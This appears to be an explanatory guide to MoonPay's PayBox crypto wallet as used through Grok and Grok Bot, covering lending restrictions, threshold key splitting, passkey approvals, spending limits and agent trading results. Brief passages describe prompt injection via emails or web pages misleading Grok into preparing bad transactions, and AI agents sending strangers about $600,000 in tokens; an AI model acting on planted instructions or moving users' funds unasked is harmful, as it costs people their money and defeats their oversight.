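PayBox as a whole is probably widely available, but Kamino lending isn't, whichever assistant a person uses. Solana Compass says this directly in its report on Grok and lists the same four exclusions. The Paypers describes them as restrictions on the Kamino plugin, which is part of PayBox rather than any one assistant. Grok also reaches Kamino through PayBox's server, so switching from Claude to Grok probably wouldn't get around the restrictions.

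However, MoonPay hasn't confirmed this in its own announcement about Grok, which doesn't mention Kamino, lending or any excluded country. MoonPay's *Terms of Use* (2026), last updated on 6 August, has no country list for Kamino, which PayBox added three weeks later. The terms only require users to live somewhere the relevant service is accessible, although they do name dozens of countries excluded from prediction markets.

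The published exclusions also leave it unclear whether people in some countries, such as Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, can lend. These three aren't EU members but follow many EU financial rules, and MoonPay groups them with the EU when it lists which tokens customers can buy. Someone there should check before putting USDC into a PayBox wallet to lend it. Access can also differ by token within a permitted country. Crowdfund Insider notes that MoonPay has given no timeline for a wider launch.

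Even leaving lending aside, "global" is an exaggeration. MoonPay lists 43 countries and territories where its services are unavailable, including China, Japan, Nigeria, Pakistan, Russia and Ukraine. PayBox doesn't require a MoonPay account, so the full list may not apply to it, but people in those places can't count on buying crypto from MoonPay. In Canada, MoonPay sells crypto but not stablecoins, according to its developer documentation. A Canadian who wanted to lend USDC would have to get it elsewhere or buy another token and swap it for USDC.

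When PayBox launched in July, MoonPay's sample commands included "Maximize yield using Aave." Aave is another lending protocol, but a month later MoonPay called Kamino PayBox's first lending and yield plugin. Aave may never have worked fully, or it may have worked without a dedicated plugin. The reported exclusions are for Kamino, so it's unclear whether someone in an excluded country could lend through Aave.

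### Whether Grok users can borrow

Grok users in permitted countries can probably borrow as well as lend. MoonPay announced lending and borrowing for ChatGPT and Claude, which use the same PayBox server as Grok. Solana Compass reports that Grok users can "manage borrow positions", but Grigera Naón mentions only earning interest on USDC. MoonPay hasn't confirmed borrowing for Grok, so users may want to check Grok's list of PayBox tools before sending any SOL to the wallet.

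### How MoonPay checks where a user is

MoonPay hasn't explained how it blocks people in excluded countries. Kamino's program can't block them because it doesn't check identity, so the block has to be in PayBox. MoonPay's identity check for buying crypto shows where a customer lives, but someone who funds PayBox from another wallet may never go through that check.

Another common method is to check the internet address a request comes from. This is harder with Grok than on an ordinary website because the request to lend probably reaches PayBox from SpaceXAI's computers, not the user's own device, so its address wouldn't show where the user is. PayBox could still check the user's own address when they sign in or approve a transaction.

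Under the terms, users confirm that they live in a permitted country and agree to provide any information MoonPay requests. One clause mentions anonymising proxies, which hide a user's location, but it seems mainly about copying or monitoring MoonPay's websites. MoonPay can refuse to sign a transaction or close a PayBox account without notice.

A person who got around the block would also risk MoonPay later cutting off their access while their deposit or loan stayed on Kamino, tied to their wallet. A lender would then need another way to use that wallet before they could withdraw. A borrower would need one more urgently if the price of SOL was falling, because they couldn't repay the loan or add collateral through PayBox.

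## Who controls the keys, and could MoonPay or Grok move the money alone?

Grok never receives the wallet's private key, so it can't sign a transaction itself. It can only send PayBox a request to sign. In Autonomous mode, PayBox signs without prompting the user if the request is within the user's limits.

Whether MoonPay could move the money alone is less clear. MoonPay says it can't, but Autonomous mode works only if servers can produce a complete signature while the user is away. MoonPay hasn't published who runs those servers or what would stop their operator from signing transactions the user hadn't authorized.

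All of this concerns Grok. If someone added PayBox to Grok Bot, the key would still stay with PayBox.

### What MoonPay claims

In its Grok announcement, MoonPay says that threshold cryptography and secure enclaves protect the wallet keys, so "no single party, including MoonPay or the AI itself" can see a full key or sign alone. Threshold cryptography is a kind of multi-party computation (MPC). Several computers each hold a piece of the key, called a share, and sign together without showing each other their shares. A secure enclave is a hardware-isolated part of a computer that even the computer's operator isn't supposed to be able to read. At the July launch, MoonPay said that someone who hacked a user's phone couldn't move the funds, because the rest of the key isn't on it.

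### How to split a key

Suppose the private key is 11 and all arithmetic is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23. Three computers hold the shares 4, 9 and 21. The shares add up to 34, which leaves a remainder of 11, the private key.

A thief who steals the 4 and the 9 knows that they add up to 13, but the third share could be anything from 0 to 22. If it is 0, the key is 13. If it is 1, the key is 14, and so on through all 23 possibilities, so the thief has learned nothing about the key. Real keys work the same way with numbers more than 75 digits long, so guessing is hopeless.

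This version needs all three shares, so losing one would make the wallet unusable. Many systems therefore require only some of the shares to sign. One way is to make the key the starting point of a straight line. If the key is 11 and the line rises by 5 at each step, the next three points are 16, 21 and 26, and 26 becomes 3 modulo 23. Each computer gets one point. Any two points are enough to work out the line and therefore the key, but one point alone could fit any key. The wallet software company MetaMask describes the general method, Shamir's secret sharing, which uses curves instead of lines when more than two shares are needed.

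### Signing without reassembling the key

If one computer added up the shares for every signature, it would briefly have the whole key. Threshold signing avoids this. On Solana, the main part of a signature is a number:

signature = r + c × key

Here r is a random number for one-time use, and c is a number that anyone can calculate from the transaction and some public values. Each computer can apply the formula to its own share and its own random number. With c = 3, the toy key gives:

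| Computer | Key share | Random number | Partial signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 5 + 3 × 4 = 17 |
| B | 9 | 7 | 7 + 3 × 9 = 34, or 11 |
| C | 21 | 2 | 2 + 3 × 21 = 65, or 19 |

The partial signatures add up to 47, or 1 modulo 23. Signing with the whole key and the sum of the random numbers gives the same answer, since 14 + 3 × 11 is also 47. The random numbers keep the shares hidden. A's 17 could have come from any share, because nobody else knows that A's random number was 5. The blockchain receives an ordinary signature, which can't be distinguished from one made by a single computer (Berwin D, 2026, *Threshold Signatures Explained*).

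The private key doesn't have to exist in one place, even when it is created. *MPC Threshold Signing*, an online guide, gives an example in which three computers each pick a random number and send pieces of it to the others. The private key is the sum of the three numbers, but nobody calculates that sum. The computers check the pieces against published values and stop if one of them has cheated.

An imported wallet doesn't have this advantage, because the whole key has already existed in another app, and anyone who gets a copy left there can still spend the money.

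Ethereum and compatible blockchains use a different formula, which multiplies secret numbers together. The computers can't simply add up their parts, so they need a longer protocol, such as DKLs23. *What we learned reviewing one of the first DKLs23 libraries* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, illustrates how hard such code is to check. The reviewers found that DKLs23 contains other protocols, each with its own notation and security requirements, and that some are defined only in earlier papers.

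The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, says that each company, while testing unreleased AI models, found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithms, so it is unknown whether wallet signatures are affected. If they are, splitting the key might not help, because an attacker who could calculate a private key from public information wouldn't need the key shares.

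### Who holds the shares

MoonPay hasn't published how many shares a PayBox key has, how many are needed to sign, or who runs the enclaves. PayBox uses technology from Sodot, which MoonPay (2026) bought in April, and Sodot's example projects for developers show two quite different arrangements.

In one of Sodot's examples, two servers create a key together, and each keeps one share. The servers can be in different companies' clouds, and two separate organisations can run them. If one company runs both, it can sign without the user's device. In the other example, the user has one share, which they can back up to Google Drive, and a server has the other, so the company running the server can't sign without the user's device.

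PayBox is probably closer to the first. MoonPay engineer Neeraj Prasad told The Block that the key is split across secure hardware environments, which suggests servers rather than phones. Autonomous mode is stronger evidence, since it couldn't work with the user's phone switched off if every signature needed a share stored on the phone. But MoonPay warns in its terms of use that losing "your key share" may mean losing the wallet, which suggests that users hold something too, possibly a backup share that everyday signing doesn't need.

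Other wallet companies are more open about this, and their arrangements vary a lot. Circle's *Key management* describes "user-controlled" wallets with two shares, both on servers that Circle runs. DFNS, which provides wallets to other businesses, stores all the shares by default. Fireblocks' *Main Capabilities* describes consumer wallets with one of the two shares on the user's device. MPCVault puts one share on the user's device and the other two in different companies' clouds, with a different brand of enclave in each, so that a flaw in one brand doesn't expose both cloud shares.

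| Service | Where the shares are | Can servers sign without a share from the user's device? |
|---|---|---|
| Circle (user-controlled wallets) | Two servers run by Circle | Yes, after the user logs in |
| DFNS (default) | Servers run by DFNS | Yes |
| Fireblocks (embedded wallets) | User's device and a Fireblocks server | No |
| MPCVault | User's device and two cloud enclaves | No |
| PayBox | Enclaves; number and operators unpublished | Almost certainly, given Autonomous mode |

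"No single party" can therefore mean no single server, even if one company runs all the servers. This is more likely for PayBox because of Sodot's history. The Paypers' *MoonPay acquires Sodot and launches institutional platform* describes Sodot's products as self-hosted, meaning that the customer runs the servers, and PayBox's customer in this sense is MoonPay. Even if MoonPay ran one server and Sodot the other, both would belong to the same group. The group would be unable to sign alone only if an unrelated company held a share required for signing, and MoonPay hasn't named such a company.

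MoonPay says in its help pages that it never holds a user's "full private key", which would still be true if it held every share of the key, each on a different machine. PayBox is "non-custodial" in the sense that no single computer is supposed to have the whole key and the user can take a copy of the key and leave the service. A hardware wallet, which keeps the key on a device in the owner's possession, gives a stronger guarantee because its manufacturer has no part of the key to sign with.

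### What stops the operator in Autonomous mode?

In Always Ask mode, the user approves each transaction with a passkey. If the enclaves check that approval themselves before using their shares, the operator can't fake it. In Autonomous mode, there is no new approval to check, so the protection comes from what MoonPay calls a "policy layer", software that compares each request with the user's limits.

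Whether someone could bypass the user's spending limit depends on where this software runs. Suppose a wallet holds $5,000 and the user lets Grok spend $50 a day. If the policy layer is on an ordinary server that sends the enclaves transactions to sign, anyone who controls that server could order a $5,000 transfer, and the enclaves would produce a valid signature without anyone seeing the key. If the enclaves check the limits themselves, they would reject the transfer.

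Turnkey, another key-management company, uses the second design. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, Turnkey runs its policy engine inside enclaves along with key generation and signing. MoonPay hasn't said where PayBox's policy layer runs.

The operator must also be unable to raise the limits. MoonPay says every permission change needs a new passkey approval. In the safest version, the passkey would sign the new limits and the enclaves would check that signature. But MoonPay's description also fits an ordinary server that asks for the passkey and then updates a database, which an employee or hacker might be able to edit directly.

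Enclaves have a similar weak point. AWS's enclaves have no permanent storage, administrator login or outside network connection. In a design published by AWS, each enclave encrypts its share before storing it elsewhere. A separate service allows decryption only after the enclave proves that it is running an approved program, a process called attestation. This would stop an administrator from simply copying the share, but a person who could approve new software for every enclave could install a version that ignores the limits.

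Splitting the key helps most when different people control each part. Zenrock's *dMPC enclaves* argues that an attacker would have to break into several independent systems at once. Two servers that share administrators and software updates aren't very independent. Attestation can let outsiders check which program an enclave is running, but MoonPay's PayBox guides don't give users a way to do this.

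So someone who uses Autonomous mode has to trust MoonPay's staff, its control of software updates, the enclave hardware and the code that checks the limits. Always Ask probably requires the same trust. A user can switch modes with a passkey, and MoonPay doesn't mention moving any shares when they do, so the servers can probably produce a complete signature in either mode. Always Ask does protect the user from Grok, because Grok can't approve its own requests.

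According to the terms, MoonPay can't produce a valid signature without the user's authorisation, but turning on Autonomous mode counts as authorisation for anything within the limits. The claim that MoonPay can't sign alone is a contractual statement rather than technical evidence. There are no public reports of MoonPay moving a PayBox user's money without permission, though PayBox is only a few months old. It makes sense to treat PayBox as a spending wallet and keep larger savings elsewhere.

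### Audits and published code

Outside firms have examined Sodot's technology, but no public audit of PayBox has turned up. The Paypers reported in its coverage of the acquisition that Trail of Bits, NCC Group and Halborn had audited Sodot's platform. The platform also has a SOC 2 Type 2 certification, for which an auditor checks that a company followed its own security procedures over a period. The audits and certification came before PayBox launched, so they can't have covered the finished product.

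The audit reports are hard to find. NCC Group's *Reports*, a selection of the firm's public reviews, includes nothing on Sodot for 2024 or 2025. Trail of Bits publishes only reports its clients clear for release. Without the reports, outsiders can't tell which parts the auditors examined, what problems they found or whether Sodot fixed them. Even a good report on the signing code wouldn't show who controls PayBox's servers.

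No public source code for PayBox's policy layer or enclaves has turned up either. Sodot's example code is public, but the second example depends on a software package that developers can download only with a token from Sodot.

MoonPay's *What is an MPC wallet* is more cautious than the PayBox announcements. It says that these wallets' security depends on how well the company has built them, and that MPC doesn't stop a user from approving a bad transaction.

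MoonPay's best-known figure for Sodot isn't evidence about security either. In April, MoonPay said Sodot had secured over $50 billion in transactions. By July, the figure had become more than $50 billion "in assets". These measures differ because moving the same $1,000 ten times makes $10,000 of transactions but involves only $1,000 in assets.

### Passwords and documents that Grok can read

PayBox also stores passwords, identity documents and API keys, which are codes that let software into an online account. It calls these secrets and doesn't give them the same protection as wallet keys. When Grok asks for a transaction, PayBox returns a signature or a transaction number, but Grok can receive the secret itself if the user has let it use that secret. MoonPay's setup guide tells users to store only what they are comfortable sharing with their AI. Users can also make PayBox ask for their approval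 before each release.

A stored secret can therefore give Grok a way to move money without PayBox. For example, if a user stores a password or API key that allows withdrawals from a crypto exchange account, an AI with the right tools could withdraw funds without going through PayBox, so PayBox's spending limits wouldn't apply. Storing another wallet's recovery phrase would be even worse, because anyone with that list of words can recreate the wallet's keys.

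Cutting off Grok's access doesn't take back what it has already received. The user can change a password, but not the details on a passport. If the user connected PayBox to Grok Bot instead, a secret could also end up on the cloud computer that all their Bots share.

### Exporting the key

Users can export their private key from the PayBox dashboard at any time, and MoonPay's terms recommend doing so. PayBox sends the key only to the user, never to an AI. Someone with the key can use the same wallet in another app without MoonPay's permission.

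However, exporting the key undoes much of the benefit of splitting it. Anyone who has the exported key can move everything in the wallet, without PayBox's limits or approval steps. It is safest to keep a copy offline. The user shouldn't paste it into Grok or store it in PayBox as a secret, where an AI could receive it in raw form.

An exported key is worth testing before the user relies on it, by opening the wallet in another app and sending a dollar from it. MoonPay warns in its article on MPC wallets that moving one to another provider is often not simple. Many Solana wallet apps expect a "seed", a number from which they calculate the key, and a key created in shares may not have one. Solana and Ethereum also use different kinds of key, so a user with money on both may need two exports.

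### Frozen accounts

Even if MoonPay can't spend a user's money, it can stop the user from spending it through PayBox. Its support staff can freeze an account when the user reports a break-in, and its terms allow it to suspend access for any reason. MoonPay can also check the addresses a user sends money to.

A freeze affects only PayBox. The tokens stay at the same blockchain address, and a user who has already exported the key can still move them with another app. MoonPay doesn't say whether a user can export the key from a frozen account, which is a good reason to export it early.

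The "kill switch" in PayBox's settings cuts off every connected AI at once, but neither it nor a freeze can stop a thief who has a copy of the key. A key can't be changed like a password, so the owner would have to move everything to a new wallet before the thief takes it.

### Losing the passkey

A user who loses their passkey but has a working copy of the private key can still reach the money through another app. Without a copy, they depend on PayBox's recovery process. MoonPay's FAQ tells users to follow the process they set up when they joined, but doesn't describe it. Some phones and browsers back up passkeys to the owner's Apple or Google account, so losing the phone doesn't always mean losing the passkey.

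The terms conflict on whether MoonPay can help a user who loses a key. The general section on wallets says MoonPay may sometimes be able to help recover it, and mentions encrypted backups that MoonPay holds. The PayBox section says MoonPay can't recover or reconstruct keys or shares, and that loss of access may be permanent. The PayBox section takes priority where the two differ, so a user shouldn't count on MoonPay to restore access.

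Easy recovery could also help thieves. If support staff could restore access for someone who had lost everything except an email address, a hacker who had broken into that person's email might be able to persuade staff to hand over the account.

### If MoonPay shuts PayBox down

The tokens would remain on the blockchain, and anyone with a working exported key could still use them through another wallet app. The kUSDC receipts for money lent through Kamino are also in the user's wallet, so the user could open that wallet in another Solana app and withdraw the money through Kamino's own website.

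Someone who hasn't exported their key can do so only while MoonPay keeps the export page running. The terms mention "appropriate notice" before a service is removed, but they set no minimum notice period and don't promise that exports would continue.

Some competitors give customers a way to recover their keys if the company's service is unavailable. For example, io.finnet's *About Trustless MPC (tMPC)* describes an open-source tool that customers can use to rebuild a key offline from their own backup files and passphrases. MoonPay hasn't announced a similar tool for PayBox, so the user has to make a backup while PayBox is still working.

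## How does a user approve a trade, and what does the approval cover?

A Grok user approves a trade with a passkey on a PayBox screen, and the approval covers only that trade. If Grok changes the amount or the destination afterwards, it needs a new approval. A user who has let Grok trade alone doesn't see this screen for trades within their limits. MoonPay's guides don't mention a daily cap, so those limits may restrict only the size of each trade. The guides also don't specify whether Grok needs approval for each trade by default, so a user should check this setting before putting money in the wallet.

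PayBox runs all of these checks. Grok has no documented approval step of its own, but Grok Bot, a separate agent product, can stop a request before it reaches PayBox.

### From a sentence to a signature

Suppose a user asks Grok to swap $100 of PYUSD to SOL. According to MoonPay, the request then goes through these steps:

1. Grok sends the details of the swap to PayBox.
2. PayBox checks which AI client sent them.
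3. PayBox compares the swap with the grant, the set of permissions and limits the user has given that client.
4. If the grant lets Grok make the swap alone, PayBox signs it straight away.
5. If not, PayBox puts the swap on hold and sends the user a notification on their phone or the web.
6. The user reads the details and approves with a passkey, or denies the request.
7. After an approval, PayBox carries out exactly that swap, logs it and returns the result to Grok.

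For step 2, MoonPay's help pages describe a "client key", a secret that identifies one AI client. Grok users don't have to copy one. According to MoonPay's instructions, they instead sign in through OAuth, a standard way to let one service use another without sharing a password. This presumably gives Grok an access token that does the same job as the key. A thief who stole the token could send requests as if they were Grok, but only for actions that Grok's grant allows.

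Grok may send a request that the user didn't clearly ask for. SpaceXAI's guide says that Grok can use a built-in connector's tools automatically whenever a question relates to that service, and that tools from custom connectors are available in the same way. A user who gets an unexpected PayBox notification should therefore deny it, then check the conversation.

### Why a passkey resists phishing

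A passkey is a pair of keys, separate from the keys that control the wallet. The private half stays on the user's device or in their Apple or Google account, and PayBox has the public half. To ask for approval, PayBox sends the device a random number called a challenge. The device signs the challenge after the user gives a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, and PayBox checks the signature with the public half.

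In a phishing attack, an attacker uses a fake website to trick someone into typing a password or one-time code, then enters it on the real site. A passkey is never typed, and the browser ties it to the web domain where the user registered it, so a copy of PayBox at a slightly different address can't use it. Grok can't use the passkey either, because it has no access to the user's device. An attacker could still use a fake page to ask for an exported private key, which PayBox never needs for an approval.

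Passkeys don't protect a user who approves a bad trade on PayBox's real page. The fingerprint prompt normally shows only the website's name, so the user has to read the trade's details on that page before touching the sensor.

### Why an approval can't be reused or enlarged

MoonPay says each approval works for a single action and expires after use, but it hasn't published how PayBox enforces this. PayBox might calculate the challenge from the trade itself. A $100 swap would then produce a different challenge from a $1,000 swap, so a signature for one wouldn't work for the other. If PayBox also marked each challenge as used, nobody could use the same approval twice. PayBox might instead keep a record that links each approval to a trade, which would work as long as nobody tampered with the record.

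According to MoonPay's help pages, a change to the amount, merchant, destination, contract, function or name of a stored secret requires a new approval. A contract here is a program on a blockchain, and a function is one of the actions it can perform.

An approval fixes the instruction but not all of its results. The price of a swap can still move within the slippage limit. A user who approves a Kamino loan doesn't get another approval request before a liquidator sells their collateral, because the liquidator doesn't need PayBox's signature.

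Some transactions also give another program lasting permission to take tokens. On Ethereum and compatible blockchains, a user who wants to swap PYUSD often first has to let the exchange's contract withdraw it from their wallet, through a function confusingly named "approve". Many apps request permission for an unlimited amount so the user doesn't have to repeat this step. A malicious contract with that permission can later take all the PYUSD in the wallet. PayBox doesn't have to sign the withdrawal, so its spending limits can't stop it.

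### What the approval screen shows

Each request shows:

- the AI client that sent it
- the wallet or other credential it would use
- the merchant, website or destination address
- for a payment, the amount and currency
- for a wallet operation, the blockchain, contract, function and value
- for a secret, its name and whether the AI would receive it in raw form
- the time the request expires

A lay user can see whether the request comes from Grok, whether it names the right wallet and whether a $100 payment has become $1,000. Few people could tell whether a contract address is correct. An Ethereum address has 42 characters and a Solana address usually has 43 or 44, and neither shows who wrote the program. The user would need to compare the whole address with the one on the project's official website, because scammers can generate addresses with the same first and last few characters.

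Function names help a little more. "Transfer" normally sends tokens and "swap" exchanges them, but the programmer chooses the name, so a function called "claimReward" could take money. MetaMask's *Sign messages and transactions*, a guide to the company's command-line wallet, tells users to decode unfamiliar transaction data before sending it and to treat the transaction as higher risk if the decoder can't identify the function. MoonPay doesn't mention a decoder or a plain-language warning on PayBox's approval screen.

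The word "value" could also mislead users, because on Ethereum it normally means the amount of ether sent with a transaction. Someone giving a contract unlimited access to their PYUSD sends no ether, so the value would be zero. PayBox may convert this into something more useful, but if it doesn't, a user could see "approve" with a value of zero and wrongly assume the transaction is harmless.

A user can reasonably ask Grok what a function does, but the answer isn't an independent check. If a malicious website misled Grok into preparing the transaction, Grok's explanation may be wrong in the same way. When the address and function are unfamiliar and the amount matters, denying the request is safest.

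### The approval settings

MoonPay describes two settings in its launch release and three in its help pages:

| Launch release | Help pages | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Always Ask | Always approve | The user approves every transaction |
| Not mentioned | Approve above limit | Small transactions within the grant go through; the user approves the rest |
| Autonomous | Autonomous within policy | The AI acts without asking, within the grant |

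"Always approve" is an unfortunate name, since it could easily mean that PayBox approves everything automatically. It means the opposite.

All three settings probably exist, since MoonPay also describes three in its terms of use. It may have left the middle one out of the launch release for simplicity. Solana Compass' *MoonPay PayBox launches in Grok* and The Paypers' *MoonPay expands PayBox payment tool to Grok* report only Always Ask and Autonomous for Grok. MoonPay's Grok announcement names no settings, though it mentions passkey approval and user-defined limits.

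None of these sources gives a default setting. According to the help pages, the user chooses a setting when they create each AI client. But the seven steps for connecting Grok end with the OAuth sign-in and don't include this choice. It may come up during the sign-in, or PayBox may choose a setting itself. After connecting, a user can check the PayBox dashboard, then ask Grok for a very small transaction and see whether a notification arrives.

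It is also unclear whether one client can have different settings for different wallets. The Paypers reports that users set permissions for each credential, so someone could keep one wallet on Always Ask and another on Autonomous. According to the help pages and terms, the setting applies to the AI client, so Grok would follow the same one for every wallet it can use. The help pages and terms are probably right because they describe the setup in more detail.

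Always Ask suits most people who trade occasionally, because one more fingerprint scan adds little effort to a $500 swap. The middle setting is more useful for frequent small purchases, such as database searches that cost a few cents each through x402. Autonomous makes sense mainly for tasks that have to run while the user is away.

### What goes into a grant

A grant specifies which wallets and secrets Grok can use and what it can do with them, such as signing transactions. The grant can also restrict Grok to certain merchants, blockchains and contracts and set a spending limit. MoonPay recommends starting with one wallet, one approval setting and a low limit.

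For example, someone who wants Grok only to lend USDC could allow one wallet, the Solana blockchain and Kamino's lending program. If Grok then tried to buy a token on an exchange, the exchange's program wouldn't be among the programs the user allowed.

A list of permitted contracts protects less against theft if it includes the program that handles ordinary token transfers, because that program can send tokens to anyone. A list of permitted recipients would block transfers to anyone else. Circle's *How-to* guide for its own AI wallets describes such a list, but MoonPay lists restrictions on merchants and contracts and doesn't mention recipient addresses.

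MoonPay's help pages are inconsistent about requests outside a grant. According to one, the AI can't act outside the grant at all. According to another, the "Approve above limit" setting sends any request that is too large or out of scope to the user for approval. The most likely explanation is that a one-off approval can override the limits in that setting, while PayBox rejects such requests in the Autonomous setting.

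### Why the kind of spending limit matters

A $50 limit per transaction doesn't stop an AI from making twenty $50 transactions, totaling $1,000. At one every 15 seconds, that takes five minutes.

Lightspark's *Policies and permissions*, a guide to AI-agent payment controls from a company other than MoonPay, lists four common limits: the amount per transaction, per day and per month, and the number of transactions per day. The table shows how much an AI could send from a wallet holding $10,000 under different combinations of these limits.

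| Limits | Most in one day | Most in one month (30 days) |
|---|---|---|
| $50 per transaction | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| $50 per transaction, 5 transactions a day | $250 | $7,500 |
| $50 a day | $50 | $1,500 |
| $50 a day and $200 a month | $50 | $200 |

With only a per-transaction limit, it would take 200 transactions to empty the wallet, which software could easily make in a day.

If a $50 daily limit resets at midnight, an AI could spend $50 at 11:59 p.m. and another $50 two minutes later. A rolling limit prevents this by counting all spending in the previous 24 hours. Circle lets users cap USDC transfers over a rolling period.

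PayBox offers "spend limits", but MoonPay's help pages don't explain whether they apply to each transaction, each day or something else. The only evidence is the middle approval setting, which compares the size of a single operation with a threshold and so suggests a per-transaction limit. PayBox may also have a daily cap. If the dashboard doesn't show one, it's safest to assume that Grok could repeat any permitted transaction until the wallet is empty.

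It is also unclear how PayBox counts different transactions. Twenty $50 swaps move $1,000 but lose the user only about $5 if each swap costs 0.5%, because the user still owns the tokens they bought, while twenty $50 payments to a thief lose the full $1,000. Giving a contract unlimited access to a token might count as $0, because no money moves at that moment.

The wallet's balance is a more dependable cap on losses. If Grok can use only a wallet holding $100, and the user has to approve any top-up, the most Grok can lose is roughly $100, even if the user has misunderstood the limits. Borrowing doesn't change that maximum much, because a Kamino loan needs collateral from the same wallet.

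### If the user doesn't answer

If the user ignores a request, it expires and Grok can't go ahead with it. Grok would have to send a new request, which needs its own approval. MoonPay doesn't publish how long a request lasts, but the approval screen shows the expiry time.

A slow approval can also cause a swap to fail. A Solana transaction normally has to reach the network within a minute or two of being prepared, so PayBox may need to refresh some technical data after the user approves. If PayBox keeps the original price limit and the market has moved too far, the exchange will cancel the swap. The user then loses at most a small network fee and can ask Grok for a new quote.

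### The activity log

PayBox logs every request, approval, denial and timeout, along with every signature, payment token or secret it gives to an AI. Each entry lists the client, the credential and details such as the amount and contract. Users can read the log in the dashboard, and PayBox emails them the entries. MoonPay calls the log "append-only", meaning PayBox can add entries but not change old ones.

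In Autonomous mode, an email may be the first sign of a mistake, and by then the transaction is probably final. The log can still help the user spot a pattern early, such as a series of small payments to the same unfamiliar address. It doesn't show why Grok made a request, so the user also needs to keep the conversation. The user can independently confirm what left the wallet with a blockchain explorer, a website that displays public transactions.

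### Cutting off access

A user can revoke Grok's access from the PayBox dashboard at any time. MoonPay says this stops new requests immediately and makes the client key useless. MoonPay tells anyone who suspects a break-in to use the kill switch, which cuts off every AI, and then contact support.

It's better to revoke access in PayBox than to just delete the connector in Grok. Deleting the connector should stop Grok from using PayBox, but someone who has stolen the access token might still be able to use it until PayBox rejects it.

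Neither control reverses a completed transaction, closes a loan or cancels a contract's existing permission to withdraw tokens. To cancel that permission, the user has to send another transaction that sets the permitted amount to zero. If they've stopped every AI client, they may need to send it from another wallet app.

It isn't clear how easily a user can restore access after using the kill switch. According to the FAQ, the switch revokes every client's access, but MoonPay's terms describe it as suspending access. If it revokes access permanently, the user would have to connect Grok again.

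### What Grok Bot checks

Someone who adds PayBox to Grok Bot gets another layer of review, called Auto Review. A separate AI model checks each action before the Bot runs a command, uses a connected app or operates its cloud computer. Most actions go ahead without asking the user. For the rest, the Bot shows a card in the chat with the proposed action and waits for an answer.

Auto Review is on by default. According to xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*, it considers what the user has asked for in their own messages and doesn't count text from an email or web page as a request. This should help against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in something the AI reads. But the reviewer is also an AI model and can make mistakes, and xAI advises users not to rely on it alone.

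A card usually offers "Allow once", "Always allow" and "Deny". "Always allow" saves a rule that lets similar actions run on their own, and the user can't be sure what the reviewer will later treat as similar. Someone who clicks it for a $10 PayBox swap might not see a card for a later $500 swap. PayBox would still apply its own limits and approval setting.

Users can also write rules in plain language. A rule to ask before any PayBox transaction would be sensible, because "Ask first" rules override "Allow automatically" rules when both match. A user can have up to 20 rules of each type. Once a user has 20 "Allow automatically" rules, clicking "Always allow" replaces the oldest one.

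If the user turns Auto Review off, the Bot acts without checking first and ignores these rules, though they stay saved. An administrator on Cursor's Enterprise plan can prevent members from turning Auto Review off, but Cursor's guide says this control is off by default. Until an administrator enables the control, shared Bots also run without Auto Review in chats where nobody can answer a card.

With PayBox connected, the two companies' checks would probably combine like this:

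| Product | Auto Review | PayBox setting | Who checks a transaction within the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | Not available | Always Ask | The user, in PayBox |
| Grok | Not available | Autonomous | PayBox's software only |
| Grok Bot | On | Always Ask | Auto Review, then the user in PayBox |
| Grok Bot | On | Autonomous | Auto Review, which may ask the user, then PayBox's software |
| Grok Bot | Off | Always Ask | The user, in PayBox |
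| Grok Bot | Off | Autonomous | PayBox's software only |

A user with Auto Review on and PayBox set to Always Ask may have to approve the same trade twice. An approval card from an active chat doesn't expire on a timer, but xAI says approvals for work that started without the user, such as a scheduled routine, expire after about 30 minutes. PayBox's own expiry timer probably starts only after Auto Review has let the request through.

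### Cards saved in Grok Bot

PayBox's limits don't apply to a payment card saved in Grok Bot's Vault. The Bot can fill in that card at a checkout without a separate approval for each payment. An "Ask first" rule for purchases should still stop it, as long as Auto Review is on. xAI says people who want to approve every payment shouldn't save the card.

The official guides disagree about whether the Bot can see the card. Cursor tells administrators that Bots fill in cards without seeing the details. But xAI's page, updated on 23 November, says the Bot can read a saved card's number and security code when the chat is in Grok Bot's own app. Users should assume it can, since the xAI page is more specific and explains that the Bot needs these details so it can type them in at checkout.

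### When Grok Bot needs a passkey

Grok Bot can't complete a passkey step by itself. xAI's *Use Grok Bot* explains that the Bot hands control of the cloud computer to the user, who completes the step and then tells the Bot to continue. The same happens when a bank wants to verify a card payment or a website requires approval on another device. What appears to be an earlier version of the instructions also listed payment confirmations in general, but for payments the current version lists only bank card verification.

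A PayBox approval probably wouldn't need this handover, because PayBox sends its notification to the user's own phone or browser. It's better to approve there, because a login to the PayBox dashboard on the cloud computer could stay open for all of the user's Bots.

Grok Bot's browser can use a hardware security key, a small device such as a YubiKey that can store a passkey, when it is plugged into the user's desktop. This feature is on by default on macOS and Windows. Grok Bot asks the user before each use, so an unexpected request is a reason to refuse.

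## What is known about how AI agents handle crypto?

No published test, loss or complaint involving PayBox in Grok has turned up, and MoonPay's announcement of the Grok connection doesn't mention a trial. This isn't strong evidence that PayBox is safe, because the connection is about three months old, its number of users is unknown, and someone who lost $50 might never complain in public.

The closest evidence comes from AI agents other than Grok Bot. Most of the language models that traded crypto in Alpha Arena, the best-known public contest, lost money, including a Grok model that lost 45% in 17 days. In two incidents, one of which involved Grok's account on X, agents sent strangers tokens worth about $600,000 in total. Asking the owner first would probably have stopped both transfers, but it wouldn't have improved the trading.

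### Alpha Arena's crypto contest

In October 2025, the AI startup Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each in real money to trade perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies, including Bitcoin and SOL, without human help. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* reports that all six received the same instructions and the same kind of price data every two or three minutes, but no news. They could take positions of up to 20 times the money they put down, according to *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Sina.

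The final balances below follow from the profits and losses in Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*:

| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,232 | +22.3% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | +4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | −30.8% |
| Grok 4 | $5,469 | −45.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,329 | −56.7% |
| GPT-5 | $3,733 | −62.7% |

Together they lost $16,829 of the $60,000, or 28%.

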